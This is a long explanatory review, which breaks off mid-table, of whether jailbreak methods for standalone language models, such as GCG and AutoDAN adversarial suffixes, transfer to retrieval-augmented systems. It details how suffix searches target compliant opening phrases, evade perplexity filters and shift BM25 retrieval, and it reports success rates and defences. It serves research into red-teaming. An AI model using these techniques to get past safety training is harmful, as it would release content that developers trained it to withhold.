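# Do red-teaming methods built for standalone language models work on retrieval-augmented systems?

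## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and what would it mean for an attack to transfer to it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and the system adds them to a large language model's prompt before the model answers. The technique is popular because it gives the model recent information without retraining, makes answers easier to trace to a source, and reduces invented facts.

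Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses. For language models, this usually means looking for prompts that make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers built most of the automated methods for models that see little besides a user's message. There is little direct evidence on whether those methods also work on RAG systems. The main study, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), tested two of them on both standalone models and RAG systems.

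### One question, followed through the system

Suppose someone asks a plain language model a harmless question, such as which country was the first to host the football World Cup twice. With no documents in its prompt, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, usually called parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) represents this as y = f(x), where x is the input text and y is the output text.

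A RAG system starts with a corpus, the collection of documents it can search. An and colleagues used English Wikipedia, split at paragraph breaks into about 20.5 million pieces, and treated each piece as a document. A retriever compares the question with these documents and returns the k best matches, five in their main setup. Their retriever was BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. A dense retriever instead turns the question and each document into vectors and picks the documents whose vectors best match the question's. For the World Cup question, the top five might include a history of the tournament, a paragraph on Mexico in 1986, and an irrelevant paragraph about a stadium that shares words with the question. Some systems add a reranker, another model that reorders the candidates, but An and colleagues' pipeline had only a retriever and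 a language model.

Next comes the prompt template, which is a form with blanks: an instruction, then the documents, then the question. The completed form goes to the generator, an ordinary language model, which (if all goes well) answers "Mexico". An and colleagues write this as

r = G(i + D + q)

where G is the generator, i the instruction, D the retrieved documents, q the query and r the response. The plus sign stands for joining pieces of text in the template. For the plain model the formula shrinks to

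r = G(i′ + q)

The prime on the second i marks a different instruction. The plain model was told to use only its own knowledge, and the RAG model was told to use only the documents. The comparison therefore changes both whether the model has documents and what it is told to do. An and colleagues kept the two wordings as close as they could. They also ran a version that allowed both sources of knowledge, and it produced nearly the same share of unsafe answers as the documents-only version.

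*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term RAG. Its system paired the question with one document at a time, computed the probability of an answer for each pair, and combined the results, giving more weight to documents that matched the question better. An and colleagues' pipeline, described above, puts all the documents into a single prompt. This difference matters for attacks because the user's text then sits beside several paragraphs of other people's writing.

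A generator with documents in its prompt still has everything it learned in training, including anything its developers don't want it to reveal. In 2020, the best RAG model of Lewis and colleagues gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of questions on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, compared with 36.6% for a far larger model without retrieval. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the RAG model was still right in 11.8% of cases.

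### Jailbreaks, access and the success rate

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red teaming, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input to hijack its task, for instance to make it return a false summary. The survey also distinguishes white-box attackers, who have the model's parameters and can compute with them, from black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read the replies.

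A retrieval-augmented system has more parts that a tester might have access to than a standalone model does. A tester might have the model's weights, permission to query the retriever, the ability to edit the corpus, or any combination of these. An and colleagues assumed an attacker who has full access to the model and can query the retriever but can't change the corpus. Assuming full model access is generous to the attacker, since many real attackers have only black-box access, as they concede.

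Studies usually measure attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the number of successes divided by the number of attempts or of attacked requests. This rate depends on how a study defines success. Early work often counted any reply that lacked a stock refusal phrase. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) labelled 600 responses by hand in *AutoDAN* and found that this kind of matching overstated the success rate by 9% to 15%, depending on the model. Later studies often use a safety judge, a language model that labels answers safe or unsafe, but such judges sometimes label safe answers unsafe and unsafe answers safe.

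The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how attempts are counted. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes an average over all attempts from a rate that counts a request as broken if any of N attempts succeeds. An and colleagues report both. They ran each method five times on each of 50 requests per model. ASR@1 is the share of the 250 attempts that succeeded, and ASR@5 is the share of the 50 requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. If exactly one of the five attempts succeeded for every request, ASR@1 would be 20% and ASR@5 would be 100%.

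### GCG and AutoDAN

The older of the two methods is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). A chatbot's user controls only one part of the prompt, and the developer's text around it stays the same. Within the user's part, GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a search procedure picks.

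A search needs something to aim at. Aiming at one particular harmful answer would be too narrow, since a request usually has many possible answers. Zou and colleagues aimed at a target phrase instead: the opening words of a compliant reply, which agree to the request and repeat it. The bet is that a model that has begun by agreeing will carry on. Repeating the request closes a loophole, because otherwise the search could find a suffix that merely changes the subject to something the model is happy to help with. In symbols, for a target phrase t and a suffix s, the search tries to make this loss small:

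L(s) = −log p(t | q + s)

The lower the loss, the more probable the target phrase.

Tokens are discrete, so the search has to change a suffix by swapping one token for another, and there are too many possible swaps to try them all. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate, at every position in the suffix, which replacements would lower the loss most. It draws a random sample from these candidates, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, keeps the best swap, and repeats the process. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, was nearly the same but considered only one position per step, which made it much less effective. In a test of finding a single suffix for 25 harmful requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt had a success rate of 36%, compared with 88% for GCG.

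The suffixes drew the most attention for working on models that weren't used in the search. Suffixes from small open models broke GPT-3.5 on up to 47.4% of requests. The rate rose to 86.6% when a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked. By that same measure, the rate for Claude 2 was only 2.1%. These numbers are now out of date. In 2026, Luo and Han allowed GCG suffixes fifteen tries per request and succeeded on 15% of requests with GPT-4o and 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. The same requests succeeded 7% and 5% of the time with no attack.

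Zou and colleagues also found that as the search went on, success against other models first rose and then fell, while the loss on the source models kept shrinking. They read this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a suffix can become too closely fitted to the exact conditions of its search. This finding bears on retrieval, although they were not considering it.

A perplexity filter easily catches GCG's suffixes because they are gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and ordinary prose scores low. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN instead builds a readable suffix from left to right, one token at a time. At each position, it scores every token in the vocabulary by adding a gradient-based estimate of how much the token would raise the probability of the target phrase to the probability that the token comes next in normal text. It then checks the best candidates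 exactly on the same two criteria and samples one. It repeats this until the choice settles, then moves on to the next position. The attack score mostly determines the choice where the grammar allows many continuations, while readability determines it where only one is plausible.

On the model Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes had an average perplexity of 12, compared with 126 for the median real user prompt and 287,884 for GCG. With a perplexity filter, GCG's success rate on new requests fell from 96.4% to zero, while AutoDAN's stayed at 88%.

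There is a trap in the name. In the same month Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, published a different method that is also called AutoDAN. Theirs is a genetic algorithm: it starts from jailbreak prompts that people wrote by hand, recombines their sentences, swaps words, and favours the variants that make the target phrase more likely. The AutoDAN in An and colleagues' experiments is the token-by-token method. (Bang An is a co-author of both papers, so at least one of the testers knew the tool from the inside.)

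### The suffix enters twice

When an attacker adds a suffix s to the query of a standalone model, the formula becomes r = G(i′ + q + s). The search changes only s, so the surrounding text is the same at every step.

Now attach it to the query of a RAG system. The generator receives i + D + q + s, which looks like the same thing with some documents in the middle. But the retriever also receives the user's text, suffix included, so

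D = R(q + s)

where R is the retriever. The suffix now acts on the answer along two paths: directly, as text in the prompt, and indirectly, through its effect on which documents are there. Swapping a single token may leave the top five as they were, or it may push one document out and bring in another, and then the generator faces a prompt that differs by a whole paragraph. GCG and AutoDAN compute their gradients through the generator only. Nothing in either algorithm accounts for the second path.

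In a frozen-context test, the tester retrieves documents once, using the original question, and keeps them fixed while the suffix changes, so the suffix can't affect retrieval. In an end-to-end test, retrieval runs again on the attacked query, as it would for a real user. The same suffix can have quite different success rates in the two tests.

Both methods are query-side attacks, in which the user's prompt carries the attack and the corpus stays clean. In a corpus-side attack, someone plants or alters a document and waits for the system to retrieve it, so the user may be innocent. A query-side suffix always reaches the generator, at least in the basic pipeline above, but it inevitably disturbs the search. A planted document has no effect unless it ranks among the top k. An and colleagues point out that earlier research on RAG safety mostly concerned poisoned corpora, and they chose to study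 what happens when the corpus is secure.

### Three things "transfer" can mean

In the papers of 2023, transfer meant moving an attack from one model to another. Here the model and its weights stay the same, and only the system around it changes. Saying that an attack transfers in this sense can mean at least three different things.

Prompt transfer is the narrowest kind of transfer. Someone finds a suffix that jailbreaks the standalone model, then pastes the same text into a RAG system built on that model to see whether it still works. Testing this takes little effort because it requires no new search.

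A method transfers if its search works when someone reruns it on the RAG system. The old suffixes may all be useless there while the algorithm finds new ones without much trouble. Rerunning a method usually takes some adapting, so it can be unclear whether the result is still the same method. An and colleagues had to choose a new target phrase, since Llama-3-8B typically opens by mentioning the documents in its prompt, and they had to reorganise the computation to fit long prompts into memory. It seems fair to still call the result GCG, but a version that also steered the retriever would be harder to call that.

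Verdict transfer concerns the conclusion that a developer draws from testing. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request in its plain form, the developer needs to know whether that result still holds once the model is connected to a corpus and released. Researchers can test this without an adversarial suffix. An and colleagues put the same harmful questions to eleven models, with and without documents, and compared the answers.

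The answers to these questions can differ for a single system. A suffix's failure when moved from the plain model to the RAG system is evidence about that suffix, but only weak evidence about what a new search on the RAG system would find. A RAG system could also resist every suffix found on the plain model and still answer harmful questions that the plain model refuses, when a user asks them directly without a suffix.

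## Do attack prompts found on a plain model still work once it reads documents?

Attack prompts found on a plain model mostly stop working once it reads documents. When An and colleagues took suffixes found on a plain model and tried them on a RAG system built on the same model, most attempts failed. Suffixes found with documents already in the prompt did better, but they also became less effective when the system retrieved its own documents. The evidence covers only two attack methods and two models released in 2024, and some features of the study's design make it hard to tell how large the loss is.

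The models were Llama-3-8B, which rarely answers harmful requests, and Mistral-7B-V0.3, which does so more readily. For each model, An and colleagues randomly picked 50 harmful requests from those it refused both with and without documents. They ran each of two methods five times per request, for a total of 500 searches per model in each experiment. Each search built a suffix for one request, and they tested it on that same request. This favors the attacker, since many transfer tests also try a suffix on requests it wasn't built for.

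### Moving a finished suffix

On the plain Llama-3-8B, both methods had a high success rate. An and colleagues then submitted the same prompts to the RAG version of the model, and most attempts failed. They repeated the test with different numbers of retrieved documents, and the failures persisted throughout. Mistral showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. (The paper's discussion gives these results as directions and leaves the rates themselves to charts.)

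AutoDAN's suffixes carried over slightly better than GCG's. An and colleagues suggest that this is because AutoDAN's are readable, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. With only 50 requests and a true ASR@5 near 50%, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 7 percentage points in either direction. That could easily produce a slight lead for one method, but it can't explain a fall from a high success rate to mostly failures.

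Even if each attempt rarely succeeds, repeated attempts can break many requests. Suppose each suffix has a 15% chance of working and attempts succeed or fail independently. Five attempts would then break a request 56% of the time, because 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56. The real figure would be lower, because attempts on the same request tend to succeed or fail together. But ASR@5 still matters to an attacker who can try five suffixes, so it should matter to the system's developer too.

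Moving a suffix from the plain model to the RAG system changes the instruction, adds several paragraphs of Wikipedia to the prompt, and lets the suffix influence which paragraphs are added. This experiment measures the combined effect of these changes, which is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether to reuse old suffixes. For these two methods, reusing them is a poor test of the RAG system.

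### Searching with the documents in place

The obvious next step is to run the search on the RAG prompt itself, but this is slow and needs a lot of memory. Both methods run the model on the whole prompt for every candidate token they check, and five Wikipedia paragraphs make that prompt much longer.

An and colleagues got around this with tree attention, a technique they adapted from research on generating text faster. It works because this kind of language model processes each token using only the tokens before it. If 500 candidate prompts all begin with the same instruction, documents and question, the model's computations for that beginning are identical in all 500, but a naive search repeats them for each prompt.

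Tree attention processes the shared beginning once and places all the different endings after it in a single long input. Later tokens can normally draw on everything before them, so the endings would affect one another. An attention mask, which is a table of which tokens may draw on which others, prevents this by letting each ending use only the shared beginning and its own earlier tokens. Each ending also keeps the position numbers it would have had directly after the shared beginning. The model therefore computes the same loss for each candidate as it would in a separate run, apart from rounding. Endings that start with the same few tokens can share those as well, which creates the branches that give the technique its name.

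As an invented example, if 500 candidates share a 1,000-token beginning and each has its own 50-token ending, testing them separately means processing 500 × 1,050 = 525,000 tokens. Processing the shared beginning only once reduces this to 1,000 + 500 × 50 = 26,000 tokens, about a twentieth as many.

The saving depends on every candidate having the same documents. If each candidate had its own five paragraphs, the prompts would diverge right after the instruction and share little. An and colleagues retrieved five paragraphs with the original question, kept them fixed, and ran the search against that one prompt. For the test, they gave the complete attack prompt to the RAG system, which retrieved documents again using the question and suffix together.

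Both methods again had a high success rate against the frozen documents. So the search still works when a prompt contains several paragraphs of retrieved text, at least for a tester with full access to the model. When the system retrieved documents afresh, the success rate dropped but remained higher than for the suffixes found on the plain model. It was highest when the system fetched five documents, the same number as in the search. The success rate fell less for Mistral's suffixes than for Llama's.

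The comparison at five documents is the cleanest in the paper because the search and the test use the same model, instruction, target phrase and number of documents. Apart from any randomness in how the model generates its answer, only the retrieved paragraphs and their order differ. The loss there must therefore come through the retriever, which GCG and AutoDAN do not account for. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) reports that tests with frozen documents also overstate the effectiveness of attacks placed in documents.

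An and colleagues therefore seem to understate one of their limitations. They used BM25 throughout and treat the retriever's performance as separate from what they were studying. That may be fair for their main safety comparison, but in the test with fresh retrieval, the retriever determines how far the prompt drifts from the one used to find the suffix. A dense retriever might respond to a GCG suffix quite differently from BM25, and the loss in attack success could be larger or smaller. Suffixes can change what a retriever returns. *DeRAG* (2025) describes one designed, without access to gradients, to control which evidence the generator gets.

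### The requests that never entered the test

An and colleagues attacked only requests that the model refused in both settings. This selection is right for the narrow question of whether a suffix carries over, because a request the model already answers needs no jailbreak, and counting it as a success would make the attack look more effective than it is.

This selection makes the result misleading as a measure of overall risk, because it excludes every request that the model refuses on its own but answers once it has documents. The RAG system is weakest on those requests, and an attacker needs no attack prompt to exploit them.

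Without any attack, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of harmful requests as a plain model and 9.2% when given documents. A hypothetical example applies those rates to 1,000 requests and adds two invented ones: a single attack attempt on each refused request succeeds 60% of the time on the plain model and 15% of the time on the RAG system.

| | Plain model | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe without any attack | 3 | 92 |
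| Refused, then attacked | 997 | 908 |
| Attacks that succeed | 598 (60%) | 136 (15%) |
| Unsafe in total | 601 (60%) | 228 (23%) |

The plain model appears four times as easy to break when judged by the attack rates, but about 2.6 times as easy when judged by the totals, so the selection explains only part of the difference here. For the totals to be equal, the attack would have to succeed on about 56% of the requests the RAG system refused, almost as often as it does on the plain model.

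When attacks are weaker, the RAG system can give more unsafe answers than the plain model even though the attack works better on the plain model. If the base rates stay the same and the attack succeeds 10% of the time on the plain model and 2% of the time on the RAG system, the plain model gives about 103 unsafe answers in total and the RAG system gives about 110. The selection therefore matters most for models that resist attacks well, and models have been getting more resistant.

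The arithmetic depends on two assumptions. The first is that a suffix works as well on requests the model refuses only without documents as on requests it refuses either way. Suffixes may well work better on the former, even on the plain model, which would raise the plain total slightly. The second is that an attacker sends the bare request first and adds a suffix only after a refusal. An attacker who always adds the suffix might lose some of the 92 answers that bare requests get, because the suffix changes what the system retrieves.

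The way requests were selected also makes it harder to compare Llama and Mistral. Each model got its own 50 requests, chosen from those it had refused. Mistral refuses less, so more of the original pool dropped out before the attack began, leaving only requests that even Mistral refused. Its smaller gap may be due to the model, the requests, or both.

### The missing control

The comparison between the plain model and the RAG system also lacks a control. An and colleagues varied the number of documents, but they didn't test suffixes found on the plain model in a RAG prompt that kept the instruction to use only the documents but included none. If a suffix failed there too, the documents couldn't be the cause. They also didn't test the suffixes with irrelevant documents.

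They did use irrelevant documents elsewhere in the paper, on harmless questions, and the results suggest that the control would have been informative. They asked each model to answer 445 questions from Natural Questions using only the documents provided. When the documents contained the answer, Llama-3-8B got 65.2% right and Mistral-7B-V0.3 got 66.3%. When they replaced the documents with five random paragraphs, Llama got 0.3% right and Mistral 12.5%. Llama almost always followed the instruction to use only the documents, while Mistral fairly often fell back on what it had learned in training.

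Mistral is also the model whose suffixes carried over better. Two models can't establish a pattern, but this fits a fairly mundane explanation for the transfer result. A suffix could fully overcome a model's safety training, and the model might still decline because it was instructed to answer only from the documents and they don't contain the answer. The attack would count as a failure even though safety training didn't cause the refusal.

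In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran the closest test to the missing control, but without jailbreaks. They used a language model to help write harmful questions, each based on a Wikipedia article that contains the answer, and put 346 of them to five open models. They supplied the documents directly, without a retriever. In one condition, the documents were random articles on safe topics. A separate model compared each response with the expected answer, and human checkers agreed with at least 95% of its labels in a sample of 100.

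| Model | Harmful questions answered correctly, no documents | With random documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Every model gave away far less when given useless documents, by a factor of three for Phi and nearly thirty for Ministral. The share of responses that safety judges labelled unsafe was also lowest in this condition for every model. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had predicted that random documents would produce the most refusals because the models would lack information. They argue that such refusals shouldn't count as safety, which seems right, since a model would stop refusing once it retrieved the right document.

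These results show that putting a model in a retrieval setting can lower the number of harmful answers even without an attack. A transfer test that reports one success rate for the plain model and one for the RAG system will count that reduction as a loss of transfer. We can't tell from this how much of An and colleagues' result comes from the template, because their documents were search results, usually on a related topic, and their prompts carried suffixes.

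### How attacks fare when they move to another model

A RAG system built on the same model has the same weights, so one might expect an attack suffix found on the plain model to transfer to it better than to a different model. For comparison, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between different models, all without documents, in *SoK*, a systematic review with its own experiments. They built attack prompts on four source models (DeepSeek-v3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) and tried them on three targets (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B).

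They report the transfer rate, which is the share of prompts that succeed on the target, and the transfer ratio, which is that rate divided by the success rate on the source. A ratio of 1 means the attack succeeds as often on the target as on the source. Six of the 13 attacks they tested illustrate the range of results.

| Attack | How it works | Average transfer rate | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
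| LLM-Adaptive | Searches for text that makes the reply open with agreement | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Uses persuasion in ordinary language | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM | Disguises the request as a harmless task | 32.3% | 0.43 |
| PAIR | Has a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | Breaks the request into parts | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| CipherChat | Encodes the request | 3.7% | 0.14 |

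LLM-Adaptive was the most successful method, but it still failed more often than it worked. It is also the method in the table most similar to GCG, because it targets the opening words of the reply. It kept a little under half of its effectiveness, while PAP had a lower transfer rate but lost a much smaller share of its effectiveness.

An and colleagues' result and these figures come from different attack methods, so comparing them can't show whether adding documents is a bigger obstacle than changing the model. Neither GCG nor Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN is among the 13 methods. (The review does include AutoDAN-Turbo, a different method in which language models write the attacks.) GCG's success also varies widely between models, as its 2023 results on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 showed. It could do badly on a RAG system simply because its suffixes are fragile to any change, not to documents in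 particular. To separate the effect of the obstacle from that of the method, someone would have to test the same attack on another model and on the original model with documents added.

The ratios above 1 come from PAIR, DrAttack and a third method called Flip, which did better on the target models than on the sources. Xu and colleagues think this happens when the source has stronger safety training than the target, so that a prompt which narrowly fails on the source succeeds on the target. If they are right, some attacks might work better on a RAG system than on the plain model, since Llama-3-8B with documents is a weaker target than plain Llama-3-8B even without an attack. An and colleagues were unlikely to see this effect in their sample because they had removed the requests on which the weakness was already visible.

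### Newer models and other kinds of attack

General searches found no repeat of these experiments on a model from 2025 or 2026, and none with a black-box or multi-turn method. This is a serious gap because the Llama-3-8B results may be a poor guide to current models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, LLM-Adaptive broke Llama-3-8B on 97% of requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, itself an old model by now, on 5%, and OpenAI's o1-mini on none. An attack has to work on the plain model before anyone can test whether it still works once the model reads documents.

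Multi-turn attacks, which lead a model towards a harmful answer over several messages, have remained more effective. One of them, ActorBreaker, succeeded on 68% of requests with Llama-3-8B, 53% with o1-mini and 35.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A suffix is fixed text and fails if the system fetches the wrong paragraphs, but in a conversation the attacker can see from the reply that the documents have led the model off course and adjust the next message. This would probably help, though the system might also fetch new documents at every turn, which could pull the conversation away from the attacker's goal. The same uncertainty applies to black-box methods such as PAIR, which also revise a prompt in response to the model's replies.

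The result also depends on how the developer builds the pipeline. Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight & Summarize*, assume the same threat as An and colleagues, a hostile user and a trustworthy corpus, but test a defence that splits the generator's job in two. One component reads the user's question and picks out relevant passages from the retrieved documents. A second, a language model, sees only those passages and writes the answer. The system checks that each passage is copied exactly from the documents and meets a minimum word count, so the first component can't pass a suffix along with it.

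In such a system, a GCG suffix would never reach the model that writes the reply. It could only influence which passages the other component selects. Cherubin and Paverd tried to use this kind of attack to assemble a harmful message from harmless documents, and found that the minimum length stopped the vast majority of attempts.

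## Why do attacks lose force when documents are added?

Researchers have isolated only one cause so far: the suffix changes which documents the system retrieves. Three other explanations are plausible. The search that produced the suffix may have fitted it too closely to a prompt without documents, the search may have optimized it to elicit opening words that the RAG system seldom uses, or the documents may make the model more likely to refuse. Most of the evidence for these explanations comes from experiments without retrieval, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the drop in attack success.

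### A suffix fitted to a different prompt

GCG and AutoDAN keep whichever tokens work best in the exact prompt they search on, so a suffix can depend on details of that prompt. Zou and colleagues suspected this kind of overfitting in 2023, when they transferred suffixes between models. Later work examined what a suffix does inside a model.

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after each user message to signal that the model's reply comes next. These markers can draw information from the suffix through attention, the operation by which a token draws information from earlier ones. When the researchers blocked this in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the attacks consistently failed. The attacks failed only occasionally when they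 instead blocked the suffix's influence on other parts of the text, such as the first words of the reply.

They also tried the reverse, copying the attention outputs at the closing markers from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. In most of the 300 pairs they tested, the failed attack then succeeded.

To measure how strongly a suffix acts on the markers, they used the fact that attention's output at a token is a sum of vectors, one for each earlier token. If Y is the whole sum at the last marker and yᵢ is the contribution of token i, the share of a group of tokens T is

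D(T) = (Σ yᵢ) · Y / |Y|², summing over the tokens in T

where the middle dot is the dot product. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1, although a single share can be negative. GCG suffixes had shares more than 1.5 times those of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the harmful request's own share shrank to almost nothing. Suffixes with larger shares also tended to work on more requests, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

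Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test prompts with documents, so their results don't show whether documents dilute the suffix. They might, since the shares add up to 1 and the paragraphs take some of the total, leaving less for everything else. But there are reasons to doubt that the explanation is so simple. In An and colleagues' template, the question comes after the documents, so the suffix still sits right before the closing markers. The paragraphs could also take their share from the instruction rather than the suffix. And a search run with documents already in the prompt finds suffixes that work, so the extra text can't be an obstacle in itself.

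If documents did draw some attention away from the user's text, attacks could become much less effective. Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested a defence that ranks the contributions from the user's text to the closing markers by attention score and cuts the top 1% to a tenth of their size. On attack prompts that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma2-2B, 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, while scores on ordinary tasks dropped by about two percentage points at most. Documents would presumably spread the loss more evenly over the contributions, so the same amount of lost attention might weaken attacks less.

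The same experiments contain more direct evidence that suffixes are brittle. Ben-Tov and colleagues took suffixes built for one request and changed only the request in front of them. The suffixes worked on an average of 35% of the other requests with Qwen2.5, 11% with Gemma2 and 2% with Llama-3.1. This differs from adding Wikipedia paragraphs, because the model may refuse the new request more firmly, but it still shows that a suffix's effect can depend heavily on the text before it.

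In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found similar brittleness when they kept the requests the same and changed the model. Suffixes built for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. The search for suffixes was also erratic, as two of the three suffixes built on both versions at once drew no harmful answers from either. An and colleagues' suffixes mostly worked on the prompts they were built on, so weak searches can't explain their result.

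Changing a model's instructions is closer to what a developer does when putting it into a RAG system. *Is the System Message Really Important to Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) reports tests of the same jailbreak prompts under different system messages, which are the developer's standing instructions at the start of a prompt. One set of prompts, made for Llama-2-7B-Chat with no system message, succeeded 100% of the time without one and 7% with a long one.

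Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this test in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They built attacks on seven models with no system message, then sent the same attacks to those models with a short personality description, such as outgoing or conscientious, in the system message. None of the descriptions concerned safety, and without an attack every model refused every harmful request under all of them. The table gives the results for LAA, an attack that uses the model's next-token probabilities to guide its search.

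| Model | Success with no system message | Range across five personalities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | 10–58% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14% | 6–38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 88% | 72–84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 38–86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 90–96% |
| Mistral-7B-V0.2 | 98% | 92–100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 94–98% |

Success rates changed in both directions, which counts against the idea that attacks simply become weaker as their surroundings change. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate. With five personalities tested, some small increases would occur by chance, but a rise from 2% to 58% is too large to explain that way. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' genetic AutoDAN fell from 54% to as little as 2%.

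The Llama-3-8B and Mistral rows matter most here because An and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and a later release of the same Mistral model. A new system message lowered LAA's success rate by 4 to 16 percentage points on Llama-3-8B and by at most 6 on Mistral. These results fit An and colleagues' finding of a smaller gap on Mistral, but they also suggest that new instructions alone don't necessarily ruin an attack on either model. Park and colleagues didn't test GCG, which may be more fragile than LAA, and a sentence about personality is a much smaller change than five paragraphs from an encyclopedia.

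### The wrong opening words

The best target phrase for a jailbreak search depends on how the model normally begins a compliant answer. An and colleagues found that, without documents, "Here is" worked much better on Llama-3-8B than the traditional "Sure, here is". They attribute the traditional phrase's weaker performance to safety training that covered it. With documents in the prompt, Llama-3-8B typically opens with "Based on the provided documents, I will", and Mistral with "Based on the provided contexts, here's". An and colleagues switched to these phrases for the searches with documents and say that this made the jailbreaks more effective, but they give no figures.

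A suffix transferred from the plain model was therefore optimized to produce an opening, such as "Here is", that the RAG system rarely uses. As a made-up example, suppose that with documents in the prompt, Llama begins a compliant answer with "Based" 95% of the time and with "Here" 1% of the time. The loss for the first word is then −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 for "Based" and −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 for "Here". To produce "Here is", the suffix has to overcome both the model's safety training and its tendency to open by mentioning its documents.

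If the suffix fails to change the model's usual opening, the reply begins "Based on the provided documents, I", and the next word could be "will" or "cannot". "Here is" leaves little room for a refusal, but this longer opening suits either answer, so the model complies or refuses several words into the reply. The search on the plain model never scored a suffix on its effect at that point.

Ben-Tov and colleagues have evidence that a suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening. They wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves and again blocked the suffix's influence on the closing markers. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks that had worked now failed. The pre-written openings also worked better with many of the suffixes than with meaningless filler in their place. A suffix that aims at the wrong phrase might therefore keep some of its force. Nor does an agreeable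 opening guarantee success, since in some of the failed attacks the model agreed to help and then refused.

Two studies of transfer between models suggest that the wording of the target matters a good deal. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025), the more relevant of the two, argues that requiring the exact words of a long target imposes constraints unrelated to compliance, and that these make the suffix less effective on other models. As a remedy, it tests optimising only as many tokens of the target as the attack needs. By the same reasoning, a suffix that has to produce "Here is" word for word would work less well when the model's normal opening changes.

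*Boosting Jailbreak Transferability for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a larger effect. New templates for the harmful question and the target reply raised GCG's success rate from 46% to 80% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 24% to 86% on Vicuna-7B, and halved the average number of search steps. Because both templates changed at once, the gain can't be attributed to the target reply alone.

Nobody has measured how much the mismatch weakens a suffix when it is moved to a RAG system. The mismatch also can't explain the whole pattern, because the suffixes that An and colleagues found with documents in place targeted the right phrase and still became less effective when the system retrieved documents again.

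### A suffix that changes the documents

That second loss has to come through the retriever. The retriever was BM25, which scores each passage d in the corpus against a query q by adding up a contribution from every query word w:

score(d, q) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, d)(k₁ + 1) / [f(w, d) + k₁(1 − b + b·|d|/L)]

Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. The constant k₁, commonly set to 1.2, controls how much repetition affects the score, and b, commonly set to 0.75, controls how much length does. For a passage of average length that contains the word once, the fraction after IDF(w) equals 1. Each further mention raises it by less than the one before, and with k₁ at 1.2 it cannot exceed 2.2.

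The IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. An and colleagues' corpus has 20,464,398 passages. A word found in 200,000 of them has a weight of about 4.6, and a word found in only 200 has a weight of about 11.5. (The two counts are invented.) A single rare word therefore outweighs two ordinary ones, which come to 9.3 together.

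Suppose a question contains three ordinary words, each found in 200,000 passages, and the suffix adds one word found in 200. For passages of average length that mention each word at most once, the scores are:

| Words the passage contains | Score without the suffix | Score with the suffix |
|---|---|---|
| All three question words | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Two question words | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| One question word and the suffix word | 4.6 | 16.2 |
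| The suffix word only | 0 | 11.5 |

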